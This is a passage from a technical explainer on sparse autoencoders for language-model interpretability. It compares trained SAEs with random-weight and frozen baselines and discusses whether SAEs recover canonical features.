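- SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, as a control, shared at most 15% and usually close to none.
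- More frequent latents were more likely to persist across widths and to match across datasets.

Chance can't explain these numbers, because random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine of 0.7. But a latent that mixes features can still pass the threshold. An absorbed "dog" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the true "dog" direction, so a pure latent in one SAE could match an absorbed one in another.

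Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that the learned features are the true ones. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, whether or not the network uses them. Nanda's cluster of very rare latents shared nearly the same encoder direction in two runs with different seeds, although training probably created the cluster. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two SAEs of the same width explain the same activations equally well with different latents, at least one of them is missing something.

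Peng and colleagues also predict that a parent feature lost to its children will return in a wider SAE. The best latent for words starting with "a" caught 96% of the "ab" words in an SAE with 512 latents, 24% with 2,048 and 95% with 131,072. However, L0 also rose with width, from 32 to 128. When they raised L0 in the narrower SAEs to match, the dip disappeared, so it may be mainly due to L0 being too low.

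### Random weights as a baseline in language models

Researchers often take interpretable latents and good benchmark scores as signs that an SAE has found real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by stopping part of the SAE from learning. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values. In the soft-frozen version, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

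These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

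No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on everything. The paper's main claim, that the baselines match trained SAEs, combines results from two baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Across all the layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

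The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A latent's decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any feature that training pulls it towards, whereas a typical random cosine in a space with 2,304 dimensions is about 0.02.

More importantly, both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their latents can learn when to fire. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* shows why this matters with two controls. The first shuffled the decoder of a public SAE for the same layer, so that every latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. The second used random weights, with a threshold set to keep the same L0.

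| SAE | Probing with five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Probing and interpretability scores depend only on which latents fire, so even a completely scrambled decoder wouldn't affect them. The frozen-decoder results therefore show that a high score doesn't establish that a latent's direction is correct, but they don't show that its firing pattern is arbitrary. The relevant evidence on firing patterns comes from the random-weight control and the frozen encoder, which both did worse than trained SAEs. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

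The random weights still scored 0.74 on probing, where guessing would give 0.5. When there are tens of thousands of latents to choose from, almost any property will correlate with some of them, so a good score only counts as evidence when it is compared with a baseline of this kind.

The editing result is harder to explain away, because this test does depend on the decoder and the soft-frozen SAE still matched the trained one. Decoder directions that only lean towards the features may be enough, since the test can swap many latents at once. On layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could hardly distinguish between them there. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* presents these results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence supports that narrower claim.

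### Whether "true feature" is well defined

All these tests assume that a true set of features exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of features that don't break down into simpler ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE's latents are complete by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some only replaced latents that the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. The paper also tests whether latents break down further, using the method that split the "Einstein" latent in an earlier section, and finds that many other latents are combinations of simpler ones. It concludes that SAEs may be useful without being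 canonical, and that people should choose an SAE's size to suit the task.

Peng and colleagues interpret similar observations in the opposite way. They treat the latents of their widest SAE as the basic units and describe those of narrower SAEs as "molecules" made from them. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The widest SAE had separate latents for these meanings.

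Under both accounts, narrow SAEs are incomplete, but the accounts differ on whether wide ones contain basic units. Writing one latent as a sum of others isn't enough to settle this, because "dog and animal" is "dog" plus "animal", but "dog" is also "dog and animal" minus "animal". Peng and colleagues choose between such descriptions by requiring that the true dictionary describe every input with few active features and not waste directions. Their experiments don't test whether a network's own computations satisfy this criterion.

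Even when the criterion applies, it may not determine the features uniquely. For a parent and child such as "animal" and "dog", the rearrangement at the start of this section gives a range of "dog" directions that fit the data equally well with the same firing patterns. Requiring perpendicular directions selects one of them, while minimising total strength selects the absorbed solution instead. Evidence for preferring either would have to come from how later layers of the network use the activation.
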